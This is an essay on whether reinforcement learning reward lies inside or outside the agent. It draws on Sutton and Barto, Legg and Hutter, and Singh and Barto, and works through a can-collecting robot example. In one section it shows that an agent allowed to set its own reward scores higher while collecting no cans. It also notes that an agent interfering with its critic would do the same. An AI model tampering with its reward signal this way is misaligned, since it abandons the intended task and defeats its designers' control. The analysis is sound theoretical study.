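# Whether reward in reinforcement learning is internal or external to the agent

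## What reinforcement learning is and what it means to ask where reward comes from

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward, a number it receives after each action. Nobody shows the program the right action, whereas in supervised learning it studies labelled examples of correct answers. Sutton and Barto (2018), in the field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, name trial-and-error search and delayed reward as RL's two distinguishing features. An action may bring no reward immediately but lead to situations that bring a great deal later.

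Psychologists and neuroscientists also use the term "reinforcement learning" for a kind of learning they study in animals. Collins (2024), in an encyclopedia article also called *Reinforcement Learning*, describes how the fields met. Psychologists had long known that rewards and punishments can train an animal without instructions or examples, and applied mathematicians had separately developed algorithms for artificial learners. Towards the end of the twentieth century, researchers found that the firing of dopamine neurons closely followed a quantity from those algorithms, the difference between the reward a learner expects and the reward it gets. Since then, researchers have used the mathematics to model brains as well as to build machines.

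Reward is a given in the theory, however. Collins counts "what is the reward function for animals?" among the fundamental questions that researchers often overlook, since cognitive scientists mostly take the answer for granted and AI researchers write it down in advance. Those who have addressed the question disagree, at least in their words, about whether reward is external or internal to the learner.

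### The learning loop

Reinforcement learning theory divides the world into an agent, which learns and chooses, and an environment, which is everything the agent interacts with. The agent need not be a whole animal or robot. Sutton and Barto give the example of an agent that monitors a robot's battery and sends commands to the rest of the machine. That agent's environment includes the rest of the robot as well as the room the robot is in. The term "RL agent" is useful for distinguishing the part that learns and chooses from the body that carries it, which is usually much larger.

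Agent and environment interact in steps. At step $t$ the agent receives a state $S_t$, a description of how things stand, and picks an action $A_t$. One step later it receives a reward signal $R_{t+1}$, which is a single number, and a new state $S_{t+1}$. Then it chooses again. The textbook's third chapter, *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, describes the whole environment with one function:

$$p(s', r \mid s, a) = \Pr\{S_t = s',\ R_t = r \mid S_{t-1} = s,\ A_{t-1} = a\}$$

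This is the probability that the next state is $s'$ and the reward is $r$, given that the agent took action $a$ in state $s$. The formula assumes that the state contains everything about the past that affects the future (the Markov property). The present state and the agent's action are the inputs, to the right of the bar, and the next state and the reward are the outputs, to the left. In this notation, then, the environment produces the reward along with the next state, and the agent influences the reward only by choosing $a$.

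The agent does not try to maximise the next reward alone. Its objective is the return, the sum of all later rewards with distant ones counted for less:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots$$

The discount rate $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a steady reward of 1 per step adds up to a return of 10. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the agent's rule for choosing actions: it gives the probability of each action in each state. The value of a state under a policy is the return to expect from that state onwards, and values at successive steps obey a consistency condition, the Bellman equation:

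$$v_\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{s', r} p(s', r \mid s, a)\,[\,r + \gamma v_\pi(s')\,]$$

The value of a state is the expected sum of the reward for leaving it and the discounted value of the next state. Most RL agents learn an estimate of this value function from experience and use it to choose actions.

Reward is easy to confuse with value, which is a prediction of reward. Sutton and Barto treat reward as primary and value as secondary. The agent forms and revises its own value estimates, so nobody disputes that they are inside it. Psychologists make a similar distinction between primary rewards, such as water or sugar, which appeal to an animal from the start, and secondary rewards, such as money, which become appealing because of what they predict. The dispute over where reward comes from is about primary reward.

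A second confusion concerns the word "reward" itself. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, borrow a distinction from the neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz. In ordinary speech a reward is an object or event that brings us back for more, such as a meal, whereas a reward signal is something that neurons in the brain produce. The number $R_t$ corresponds to the signal and not to the meal. The rule that turns situations into such numbers is the reward function, and the component that applies the rule is the critic. (Some RL systems also have an "adaptive critic", which despite its name learns values and sits inside the agent.)

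### A robot that collects cans

Sutton and Barto illustrate this with a mobile robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. It has sensors for finding cans, an arm and gripper for picking them up, an onboard bin and a rechargeable battery. Other parts of its control system interpret the sensor readings, navigate and steer the arm. The RL agent makes only the high-level decisions, based only on whether the battery is high or low. It can have the robot search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or, when the battery is low, return to its base to recharge.

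Each can earns a reward of 1. If the battery runs flat during a search, someone has to rescue the robot and recharge it, and the reward for that step is −3. Searching brings in more cans than waiting on average ($r_{search} > r_{wait}$), but it drains the battery. With $\alpha$ as the chance that a search leaves a high battery high, and $\beta$ as the chance that a search on a low battery ends without a breakdown, the complete environment fits in seven lines:

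| Battery now | Action | Battery next | Probability | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | search | high | α | r_search |
| high | search | low | 1 − α | r_search |
| high | wait | high | 1 | r_wait |
| low | search | low | β | r_search |
| low | search | high, after a rescue | 1 − β | −3 |
| low | wait | low | 1 | r_wait |
| low | recharge | high | 1 | 0 |

The best decision on a low battery is the one that attains the largest of three quantities, one each for searching, waiting and recharging:

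$$v_*(low) = \max \begin{cases} \beta r_{search} - 3(1-\beta) + \gamma[(1-\beta)v_*(high) + \beta v_*(low)] \\ r_{wait} + \gamma v_*(low) \\ \gamma v_*(high) \end{cases}$$

The textbook doesn't assign values to the symbols, but made-up numbers show how much the robot's behavior depends on the reward function. Suppose a search yields 2 cans on average and a wait yields 1, with $\alpha = 0.8$, $\beta = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. On a low battery, recharging is then worth about 15.3, waiting 14.7 and searching 14.0, so a robot that has learned its task well goes home to recharge. If the engineer changes the −3 to 0 but keeps the office, the battery and the learning algorithm the same, searching is worth about 16.2 and recharging 15.8. The robot will now keep searching on a low battery, and half of those searches will leave it stranded in a corridor, because a breakdown now leads to a full battery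 with no penalty.

### Four questions about one number

So where does the −3 come from? There are at least four things a person could mean by asking.

One is the *formal location* of the reward, meaning which side of the line between agent and environment it falls on. The robot's reward falls on the environment's side. The −3 is an entry in the table that describes the environment's behaviour, and the RL agent has no action that changes that number. Sutton and Barto's general rule, that whatever the agent cannot change arbitrarily belongs to its environment, gives the same result.

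*Physical location* is where the reward is computed. In the robot, this presumably happens on board, perhaps on the same processor that runs the RL agent. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* says that rewards are presumably computed inside the bodies of animals and robots, but still counts them as external to the agent. This is consistent because "the agent" and "the robot" refer to different things. An engineer could also move the computation to a separate server that received camera images of the robot and radioed back a 1 or a −3, and no entry in the table would change as long as the numbers arrived on time.

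The *inputs* are the information from which the critic computes the reward. Sutton and Barto specify the events that matter, securing a can and running the battery flat, but not which sensors register them. The obvious design reads the bin and the battery. The bin reading concerns the robot's job in the office and the battery reading concerns its own condition, so the inputs are mixed even in this simple machine. The critic also has information that the RL agent lacks, because the agent's state includes the battery level but nothing about the bin. Elsewhere in the chapter, Sutton and Barto suggest giving such a robot negative reward when it bumps into things or when somebody yells at it. That would require quite different inputs, but the reward would stay on the same side of the formal line between agent and environment.

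The last is *origin*, meaning who or what set the rule. Here an engineer did, by deciding that one rescue should cancel the reward for three cans. Most RL systems get their rewards this way. Singh, Barto and Chentanez (2004), in an earlier *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual practice as picking a problem, such as winning at backgammon, and tailoring a reward function to it, with 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Animals have no such engineer, and Sutton and Barto credit evolution with shaping the parts of our brains that generate reward signals over millions of years. An automated search could also set the rule, by trying many reward functions and keeping the one that led to the best behaviour. The resulting critic might be in the same place as the engineer's and read the same sensors.

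Someone who wanted to know whether the robot's reward is internal or external could therefore get either answer from an honest engineer.

### The two views

In the textbook view, reward is external to the agent. Sutton and Barto treat a robot's motors and sensors, and an animal's muscles, skeleton and sense organs, as part of the environment. They also place the computation of reward there, for animals as well as machines, because it defines the task the agent faces. Designing a reward signal, on their account, means designing the part of the environment that computes a number and sends it to the agent. The agent may know a lot about how reward is computed and still be unable to do the task, just as someone may know exactly how a Rubik's cube turns and be unable to solve it.

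The other view is that all reward is internal. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) hold that an animal's reward signals always arise within the animal, for example in its dopamine system. They call the usual picture, in which a critic in the outside world gives the agent reward, "seriously misleading" for anyone who wants to relate the theory to animals. In their version, the organism contains both the RL agent and an internal environment that includes the critic. Barto also wrote the textbook with Sutton, and Singh and colleagues (2010) add that this change does not materially alter the RL framework. The two views therefore probably don't contradict each other, though they sound as if they do.

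Two related uses of these terms can add to the confusion. Psychologists call motivation extrinsic when someone acts for a specific outcome, such as food or pay, and intrinsic when someone acts because the activity is interesting or enjoyable in itself. These terms distinguish reasons for acting, and on the second view the rewards behind both arise inside the organism. *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) contrasts the agent's internal goals, meaning the rewards it learns from, with its designer's goals, so "internal" there indicates whose goal it is.

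That last use is close to why a philosopher might care. In the traditional sense, an agent is autonomous if it acts on its own ends or norms, and heteronomous if something else sets them. Sutton and Barto say that the reward signal defines the agent's goal. If that is right and reward comes from outside, then an RL agent seems to be heteronomous by construction. If an organism makes its own reward, it does not seem to be heteronomous in this way.

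Both inferences are hasty. The can-collecting robot may well compute its reward inside its own casing, but hardly anyone would call it self-governing for that reason, since an engineer chose the −3. But evolution did something similar to animals, so anyone who says the robot isn't self-governing because of where its rule came from has to explain why a rat or a person is different. The inferences also depend on what "autonomy" means. Singh, Barto and Chentanez use "competent autonomy" to mean a broad set of reusable skills for handling new problems. A machine could have many such skills while learning from a reward function that someone else wrote.

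## The textbook case for placing reward outside the agent

The textbook argument for external reward depends on what an agent can control. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* draws the line between agent and environment at the limit of the agent's "absolute control, not of its knowledge", and places reward beyond that limit. In steps, the argument is:

1. Anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily counts as part of its environment.
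2. The reward computation defines the task that the agent faces.
3. An agent must not be able to change arbitrarily whatever defines its task.
4. So the reward computation is part of the environment.

Premise 1 is a convention that Sutton and Barto follow as a general rule. Premise 2 is a claim about what RL problems are, and premise 3 is a warning to anyone who sets one. None of these premises concerns anatomy, so Sutton and Barto can accept that animals and robots compute reward inside their bodies. In their chapter on neuroscience, they even compare $R_t$ to a signal that spreads primary reward through an animal's brain, though they doubt that any brain has a single master signal of this kind. Tracing every reward signal to one cluster of cells would therefore not refute them.

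An agent acts in order to influence its reward, but it cannot set that reward arbitrarily. The can-collecting robot gets more reward by searching than by waiting, but it cannot give itself a reward of 5 for a search that found no cans. The robot's arm counts as part of the environment for a similar reason. The RL agent fully controls which command it sends to the arm, but not how the arm moves, because a motor may stall or the gripper may slip.

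Knowing the reward rule does not bring it inside the agent either. Suppose the engineer gives the robot's RL agent the complete table of its environment, including the −3 for a rescue. The agent can then plan with a model, which predicts the next state and reward and so contains a copy of the reward rule. If a fault changed the −3 in that copy to 3, the agent would wrongly predict a reward of 3 for each rescue and plan to run its battery flat, but the critic would still send it −3 every time.

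### Other versions of the argument

The first edition of the textbook, from 1998, gave the reason more bluntly, saying that the agent should have only imperfect control over its ultimate goal and should not be able simply to decree that it has received its reward. It acknowledged that newcomers are sometimes surprised to find reward on the environment's side, because animals recognise most of their ultimate goals with sensors inside their own bodies. It answered that those parts of the body can be treated as outside the learning agent. The 2018 chapter leaves this passage out and relies on the general rule.

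Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig draw the boundary a little differently in their own textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. They treat reward as part of the percept, which is whatever the agent senses at a given moment, but the agent has to be "hardwired" to recognise that part as reward rather than as another sensor reading. So on their account, the disposition to treat a certain input as the thing to maximise is inside the agent. The textbook view needs this disposition too, since a number labelled $R$ has no effect on a program that ignores it.

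Legg and Hutter (2006), in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, also make reward part of the percept. They wanted a definition of intelligence that would apply to any machine. Building a goal into the agent would have limited the agent to that goal, and they couldn't assume that every agent understands language well enough to be told what to do. They instead use a reward signal, a number for how good the present situation is, which requires them to assume much less about the agent. In one of their examples, the possible percepts are (cold, 0.0), (warm, 1.0), (hot, 0.3) and (roasting, 0.0). Every agent has the same goal in the narrow sense, to maximise the second entry, which is the reward, but the environment determines what earns it.

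Legg and Hutter then question whether reward should come from the environment at all. Reward for a particular agent is an interpretation of the environment's state, not a feature of the universe itself. In humans this interpretation is built in, as with the pain of touching something hot, so reward may belong to the agent. They reject this because an agent with complete control over its reward could give itself the maximum forever, which would make the framework "meaningless". Humans can't easily do this, they add, without drugs that interfere with pleasure and pain. In their opinion, it would be more accurate to divide the framework into three parts, with a goal system standing apart from both agent and environment, reading the environment's state and rewarding the agent accordingly. They include the goal system in the environment because that is enough for their purposes.

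The argument from control shows that the goal system has to be outside the agent. This puts the goal system in the environment only if "environment" is defined as everything outside the agent, as it is in the textbook.

### Redrawing the line around the robot

The can-collecting robot can illustrate what changes when the line moves. Keep the made-up numbers from before, in which a search brings in 2 cans on average and leaves a high battery high with probability 0.8. A robot that searches on a high battery and recharges on a low one makes 1/0.2 = 5 searches on average before its battery is low, and then spends one step recharging for no reward. Its average reward per step is

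$$\frac{5 \times 2 + 1 \times 0}{5 + 1} = \frac{10}{6} \approx 1.67$$

A robot that keeps searching on a low battery averages 9/7, or about 1.29, and one that only ever waits averages 1.

Now move the critic to the agent's side. The environment no longer sends a reward. It sends a report $e$ of what happened, giving the number of cans and whether there was a rescue, and the enlarged agent applies the fixed rule $f(e) = \text{cans} - 3 \times \text{rescues}$. The old description of the environment follows from the new one:

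$$p(s', r \mid s, a) = \sum_{e:\ f(e) = r} p(s', e \mid s, a)$$

Each policy therefore produces the same rewards with the same probabilities as before. The three averages are still 10/6, 9/7 and 1, and a learning algorithm that receives these rewards makes the same updates. Sutton and Barto do something similar in their last chapter, where they discuss agents whose sensors reveal only part of the environment's state. There the environment emits only observations, and the reward is a known function of the observation, perhaps one of its components. They present this as a convenience that loses no generality.

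The result is very different if the agent can choose the number. Let it pick both a movement $a$ and a reward $x$ of at most 2 on each step. The best attainable value then satisfies

$$v_*(s) = \max_{a,\ x \le 2} \Big[\, x + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\, v_*(s') \Big]$$

and the solution is $2/(1-\gamma)$ in both states, which is 20 at $\gamma = 0.9$. To check this, suppose every state is worth 20. Then the sum is 20 whatever the robot does, only $x$ matters, and $2 + 0.9 \times 20$ is 20 again. Searching, waiting and recharging are now equally good. The robot averages 2 per step, more than the 10/6 of the best honest robot, and need not collect a single can. Without a cap on $x$ there would be no best policy at all, because a larger number would always be available.

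So moving the critic across the line between agent and environment does no harm as long as the agent's choices still cannot alter the critic's rule. Giving the agent control over the reward ruins the task wherever the critic is. In one of Legg and Hutter's own examples, the environment gives the agent a reward equal to its last action, which is 0 or 1, and the best agent chooses 1 forever. The reward comes from the environment, as their formalism requires, but the agent controls it completely. An agent that learned to interfere with its critic would be in much the same position. The example supports premise 3, about control, much better than it supports the conclusion about location.

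### Whether reward defines the task

Premise 2 rests on a broader idea that Sutton and Barto call the reward hypothesis, which is that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected total of a single number that the agent receives. In their chess example, a program rewarded for taking pieces may learn to take them even when doing so loses the game. The program has then done well at the task its reward defined, even if the designer intended a different one.

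But the hypothesis has limits. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) includes it among three assumptions that the field should examine more carefully. The paper draws on an analysis by Michael Bowling and colleagues (2023), who treat a goal as a set of preferences over outcomes. A reward function can reproduce those preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms: the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms of expected utility and a fifth about delay. One of the four, completeness, requires a genuine preference between every pair of experiences. Some philosophers think that happiness and justice can't be compared in this way, or that a walk on the beach and eating breakfast have no common measure. If they are right, no reward function captures the goals of someone who cares about both things in such a pair. The independence axiom, another of the four, also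 excludes some risk-sensitive objectives.

The textbook argument covers only tasks that a reward signal can define. Other goals have no reward function, so the question of whether reward is inside or outside the agent doesn't arise for them.

The discount rate, $\gamma$, also helps define a task. If the engineer lowers the robot's $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.5, waiting on a low battery is worth 2.0 and recharging only about 1.8. The robot's best policy is then to wait indefinitely for people to bring it cans once its battery is low. The RL agent can't change $\gamma$ at will any more than it can change the −3 reward, but the usual diagram has no arrow for $\gamma$ from the environment to the agent.

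*From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), an empirical study of RL environments, avoids this oddity by separating the task from the environment. The environment consists of fixed laws governing where the agent is and what it can do. The task adds a reward function, a discount rate and a distribution of starting states. Legg and Hutter instead remove the discount rate $\gamma$ altogether. They require that the total reward from an environment never exceed 1, so that any preference for sooner over later is contained in the rewards the environment provides.

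### Players with different goals

Yoav Goldberg, a natural language processing researcher, objects to the textbook's placement of reward outside the agent. He argues that reward belongs to the player, not the game, because people playing the same game can have different goals. One chess player may want to win, while another, playing her young nephew, may want a long game that he narrowly wins. The board and rules are the same for both players, but a good move for one may be terrible for the other.

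*From Pixels to Digital Agents* gives this objection some support, since on its definitions a single environment can support infinitely many tasks. But the textbook has an answer, because its "environment" includes the rest of the player as well as the game. The aunt's wish to let her nephew win is, in this vocabulary, part of the environment of whatever in her picks the moves. The rules of probability allow us to split the textbook's description of the environment into two factors:

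$$p(s', r \mid s, a) = p(s' \mid s, a)\; p(r \mid s, a, s')$$

Both players share the first factor, which contains the rules of chess and the opponent's replies, but they differ in the second, which contains the reward. Goldberg is right that the second factor belongs to the player, and Sutton and Barto are right that the part of the player that learns and chooses cannot rewrite it. But in Sutton and Barto's usage, two people who play the same opponent on the same board are in different environments. This is an odd way to talk, and it could easily mislead someone into thinking that goals come from the outside world.

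Technical writers don't use the term consistently either. *Reinforcement Learning in Categorical Cybernetics* (2024) lists reward among the agent's core components, alongside the policy and the value function, but then defines it as the environment's immediate response to an action. *Framework for Learning and Control in the Classical and Quantum Domains* (2023) repeats the textbook's statement that reward passes from the environment to the agent, but adds that its origin "transcends the agent and the environment as two entities". This makes sense if the origin is the person who chose the goal. Sutton and Barto describe the reward signal as "your way of communicating to the agent what you want achieved", where "you" is a designer who doesn't appear in the diagram.

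External reward also has a practical advantage. Mathewson (2024) points out in *The Reward Problem* that it lets researchers compare several agents fairly against one standard, which they can't do if each agent brings its own. But the score researchers use to compare agents need not be the signal the agents learn from, so the need for a common measure is only a weak reason to place the agent's own reward in the environment. Agent-side reward has a practical advantage too, because people who build environments would not have to design rewards as well.

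### Parts of the agent that it cannot change

Premise 1 has an awkward consequence if read strictly. An RL agent usually can't change its learning algorithm, the size of its updates, or the layout of its neural network at will. It can't set its value estimates arbitrarily either, because the algorithm revises them from experience. If everything the agent can't change arbitrarily is environment, then all of these are environment, and the only thing left in the agent is the act of choosing. Nobody draws the line there in practice. So the agent can have parts that it can't change arbitrarily, and a defender of internal reward may reasonably ask why the reward rule isn't one of them.

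Sutton and Barto reply to this with a distinction from the textbook's first chapter, between a problem and the methods for solving it. They warn that failing to separate the two causes many confusions. The learning algorithm is part of the method. If two engineers put different algorithms in two copies of the robot, they can compare how much reward each collects, because both robots face the same problem. Comparing the totals would tell them very little if the robots had different reward rules, since the engineers would then have set two different problems. On this reading, reward is outside the agent because it is part of the problem.

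The textbook treats the agent's state in much the same way. Some system has to turn raw sensor readings into the state the agent receives, and Sutton and Barto call that system "nominally" part of the environment. They say this lets them focus on decision-making and doesn't mean they consider state representation unimportant. Treating reward as external seems to serve a similar purpose, because it allows a theory of how to choose actions to apply to any reward, before anyone has settled what the reward should be.

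I would expect most RL researchers to accept this reply, but it gives up some of the original argument.

The control criterion alone no longer determines whether reward lies outside the agent, and the problem is not always separate from the method used to solve it. Sutton and Barto also allow reward signals that depend on how much progress the agent's learning is making. Two agents with different algorithms could then behave identically but receive different rewards, so a full specification of the problem would have to include the method.

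### Whether the line is a fact or a choice

*Finite Markov Decision Processes* includes an exercise on where to draw the line between agent and environment when someone drives a car. The driver's actions could be her use of the accelerator, steering wheel and brake. They could also be the torques on the tyres, which are further out, the twitches of her muscles, which are further in, or her choices of where to drive. The exercise asks whether there is any fundamental reason to prefer one of these or whether the choice is free. The chapter partly answers this by explaining that the line can go in different places for different purposes, and that choosing particular states, actions and rewards determines where it is. A complicated robot may contain several agents, with the high-level decisions of one forming part of the states that another faces.

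In the driving example, moving the line between agent and environment changes whether the muscles, pedals and tyres count as part of the agent, but the reward stays outside the agent at all four levels. Suppose the driver is rewarded for arriving on time without a crash. Wherever the line is drawn, she can't simply decide that she has arrived. If that decision were one of her actions, she could get the reward without driving.

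Moving the line can still matter for the theory. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, considers a program that learns to play video games from images of the screen and shrinks each image before feeding it to a neural network. The shrinking could count as part of the environment or part of the agent. The optimal value function will generally differ between the two cases, because the states it takes as inputs are small images if the shrinking belongs to the environment and full-size images if it belongs to the agent. Many learning algorithms behave identically either way, but the guarantees researchers prove about them can change.

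Jiang's smallest example has two situations, A and B, which occur equally often, and only one available action. The action earns 1 in A and 0 in B, and the learner can represent only one prediction, a reward of 0.5 in both. If the agent receives A and B as separate states, this prediction is always off by 0.5, which gives a mean squared error of 0.25. Even with no other source of error, a standard theorem then guarantees an average reward of only

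$$0.5 - 2\sqrt{0.25} = -0.5$$

This guarantee is worthless, since no reward in the example is below 0. If the environment instead merges A and B before the agent sees them, the action's reward is 1 or 0 at random, a prediction of 0.5 is exactly right, and the same theorem guarantees 0.5. The agent's actual average reward is 0.5 in both cases. Jiang responds with a new analysis of a standard algorithm, in which neither the assumptions nor the guarantees depend on where the line between agent and environment is drawn.

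The reward function changes in this example, even though each individual reward stays the same. It is a fixed rule if the agent can tell A and B apart and a coin toss if it can't. So even people who agree that reward is external can't say exactly what the reward function is until they decide where the agent begins.

The boundary between agent and environment may also move as the agent learns. Gupta (2024), in *The Agent-Environment Boundary*, suggests that what counts as an action or an observation can change as an agent comes to control and understand more of its surroundings. The control criterion would then place reward outside the agent only while the agent cannot set it. Designers would have to keep Premise 3 true, and a capable enough agent might make it false.

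*Three Dogmas* gives one reason why the agent's side of the line is so vague. In it, Abel and colleagues criticise the field for concentrating on modelling environments, a habit they call the environment spotlight. Researchers have a standard mathematical model of an environment, the Markov decision process, but no standard model of an agent, only examples of algorithms an agent might run, such as Q-learning. In practice, the agent tends to be whatever is left over once someone has written down the environment, including the reward. The paper recommends building a general model of agents too, which could help clarify the agent–environment boundary, among other topics.

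Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) go further in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, arguing that whether a system is an agent at all depends on a "reference frame" chosen by an observer. They start from four conditions for agency, taken largely from the philosopher Xabier Barandiaran and his colleagues: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has goals or norms, and adapts its behaviour to pursue them. They argue that each condition depends on a prior choice. For the boundary, they use Niels Bohr's example of a person with a stick, which may or may not count as part of the person, depending on the activity. For goals, they use a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees, which an observer can describe as having that as its goal. They also cite a known result that a reward function of zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour, so behaviour alone can't reveal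 which reward a system is maximising.

The paper offers a philosophical argument and leaves a formal proof to later work. If it is right, the question of whether reward is inside the agent has no answer until someone says which agent they mean. But the paper also calls the choice of frame "arbitrary", which seems too strong for the boundary. Bohr's stick shows that there can be several reasonable places to draw the line, but not that all places are equally good. An engineer who wants a robot to clear cans off the office floor has a good reason to keep it from setting its own reward. The engineer chooses where to draw the line, but once they have listed the robot's actions, it is a fact whether setting the reward is one of them. A biologist who studies whole rats has different purposes and may sensibly draw the line at the skin, which puts the machinery of reward inside the agent.

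## The view that all reward is produced inside the organism

Biologists who place the boundary between agent and environment at an animal's skin can still use RL theory, but they need a different picture of it. Barto, Singh and Chentanez supplied one in 2004, in a two-panel diagram that Barto and Singh reused with other co-authors in 2009 and 2010. They were answering a common objection to RL as a theory of motivation, which is that an RL agent gets its reward through a separate input channel and so seems able to work only for rewards that something else gives it, as a child might do chores for pocket money, and never out of curiosity. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, replies that people who think this haven't appreciated how abstract the framework is.

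### The two-panel diagram

The left panel shows the usual learning loop, with one box for the agent and one for the environment, which contains the critic.

The right panel splits the environment in two. The external environment is the world beyond the animal's body, and the internal environment is everything inside the body except the RL agent. A shaded area labelled "organism" covers the RL agent and the internal environment together, and the critic is in the internal environment. For a thirsty dog standing over a bowl of water, one trip around the loop would go like this:

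1. The RL agent decides to drink.
2. The internal environment, which includes the dog's muscles, turns this decision into an action, lapping at the bowl.
3. The external environment responds, and the dog's senses register cool water.
4. The internal environment combines this sensation with the dog's thirst. It gives the RL agent a new state, and the critic gives it a reward signal.

The left panel shows steps 2 to 4 as a single box. The right panel labels the RL agent's outputs "decisions" because, as Singh and colleagues explain in the 2010 paper, it is the muscles that act on the outside world. Some decisions affect only the animal's own body, such as secreting a hormone, which Barto counts as a possible action of an RL agent.

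An animal's internal environment contains information as well as organs. In *Intrinsic Motivation For Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Barto and Şimşek write that "the critic is in an animal's head," and they include memories and accumulated knowledge, along with blood sugar and core temperature, in the internal state that the animal's reward processes monitor.

### Rewards and reward signals

Singh, Barto and their colleagues call the left panel "seriously misleading" as a picture of an animal. Readers will probably equate the environment with the animal's surroundings, which leaves no place in the picture for its stomach or muscles. They will probably also mistake reward for something the surroundings deliver, such as a piece of cheese.

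Schultz's (2015) distinction between rewards and neuronal reward signals corrects the second mistake. Scholarpedia's *Reward* defines rewards as objects, events, situations or activities that get their positive motivational properties from processes inside the brain. On this definition, a piece of cheese on the floor is outside the rat, but it is a reward only because of how the rat's brain processes it. The cheese itself is just part of the environment's state, which leads to a taste and then to a reward signal.

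The same object can therefore produce different signals. A bowl of water produces a large signal in a thirsty dog and presumably a much smaller one in a dog that has just drunk. A signal can also occur with no rewarding object present. Barto suggests that recalling a memory might trigger a signal, and Singh and colleagues note that animals with no unmet need will work enthusiastically for electrical stimulation of the brain.

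In 2009, Singh and colleagues made one of the best-known statements of the view, that "all rewards are internal". This seems careless in Schultz's vocabulary, in which the cheese is a reward even though it is outside the animal. The wording in the 2010 paper is better: the sources of all of an animal's reward *signals* are internal to it.

### Why the mathematics stays the same

Barto and Şimşek describe the right panel as a refinement of the left one, which adds structure without changing any. The equations bear this out. Barto splits the state into an internal and an external part, $s = (s^i, s^e)$. Suppose the body turns a decision $d$ into a bodily action $b$ with probability $m$, the outside world responds according to $p_E$, and the body and its critic respond according to $p_I$. Then

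$$p(s', r \mid s, d) = \sum_b m(b \mid s^i, d)\; p_E(s'^e \mid s^e, b)\; p_I(s'^i, r \mid s^i, s'^e, b)$$

The left side is the textbook's description of the environment, with a decision in place of an action. An RL algorithm learns from the states and rewards that this function generates, and it doesn't need access to the factors on the right.

Suppose a dog's bowl is full half the time, the dog gets a mouthful from a full bowl on nine tries out of ten, and its critic sends a reward signal of 1 for a mouthful. The expected reward for deciding to drink is $0.5 \times 0.9 \times 1 = 0.45$. A second dog always has a full bowl and never misses, but its critic sends only 0.45 for a mouthful, so its expected reward is also 0.45. The two values are equivalent for the learning algorithm, but a vet would want to know whether a dog's value was below 1 because of the empty bowls and missed mouthfuls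 or because of its critic.

The right panel also leaves the agent–environment boundary where the textbook puts it. It adds a second boundary around the organism, and the critic lies between the two, so reward can be outside the agent but inside the organism. Moving the critic into the agent would be a bigger change than any in the diagram.

### What the two views still disagree about

The papers that reuse the diagram agree that an animal computes its reward in its own brain, and they credit Sutton and Barto's textbook with this point. The remaining differences are about machines and about what a reward function belongs to.

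Barto applies the diagram to robots as well as animals, and concludes that all reward signals arise within the organism. This is a substantive claim about animals, because we can tell where an animal ends without first finding its critic, but it may not be one about machines. If a robot gets its reward by radio from a server in another building, then either the claim is false or the "organism" includes the server. Stretching the organism this far would make the claim true of every machine, but uninformative. Barto says that he relies on a common-sense notion of where an organism ends and admits that this may be hard to define, and the notion is not much help with a program that runs on a thousand rented processors.

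Barto notes that an organism might also contain several RL agents, each with its own reward signal. In *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2022) describe feudal reinforcement learning, a 1993 design in which a "manager" program sets goals for "worker" programs and rewards them for reaching those goals. A worker's reward comes from another learner in the same machine, so it is internal to the machine but external to the worker.

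The other difference is whether a reward function belongs to a task or to a creature. In the textbook, the reward function defines the task, so a new task calls for a new reward function. Singh and colleagues objected to this practice in 2004. They regarded the motivational system as part of the organism and argued that it should be sophisticated enough that nobody has to redesign it for each problem. A dog, for example, has the same critic whether it is hunting, playing or learning to open a door. The diagram doesn't resolve this disagreement about how to build learning machines, because an engineer can put a critic that works only for backgammon inside a robot as easily as a general one.

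### Internal reward and intrinsic reward

Even careful writers confuse the psychologists' terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" with "internal" and "external". Barto and Şimşek conclude from the diagram that "all reward is intrinsic", using "intrinsic" to mean "internal", but then immediately redefine the word to cover only some reward. Under their new definition, extrinsic reward comes from a reward function designed for one problem, such as playing backgammon or dispatching elevators, and intrinsic reward comes from one designed to help with learning a wide class of problems. The later papers avoid using "intrinsic" to mean "internal".

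Barto rejects the idea that events outside the organism trigger extrinsic reward and activity inside it triggers intrinsic reward, and Singh and colleagues give a counterexample in each direction. In 1950 the psychologist Harry Harlow reported that rhesus monkeys would work for hours on mechanical puzzles for no outside reward. This is a classic case of intrinsic motivation, but it clearly depended on the puzzles, which were outside the monkeys. Food is a classic extrinsic reward, but how rewarding it is depends on whether the animal is full.

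The psychologist Dalbir Bindra summarised this kind of dependence in a formula that Barto quotes:

$$\text{central motive state} = (\text{internal state}) \times (\text{incentive factor})$$

One formula treats food reward as the product of an internal state, such as the animal's blood sugar level, and an incentive factor, such as how palatable the food looks. Taken literally, the formula is too simple, because it implies that an animal with no hunger would be indifferent between foods, whereas Singh and colleagues report that animals that are not hungry still prefer some foods to others. But it does show why food reward can't be attributed to only the food or only the hunger, just as a rectangle's area can't be attributed to only its length or only its width.

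Aubret and colleagues give the example of a child who does homework because the child is convinced it will eventually lead to a job. The motivation comes from inside the child's head, but it is extrinsic because the outcome that matters is the job. They also classify hunger as internal but extrinsic.

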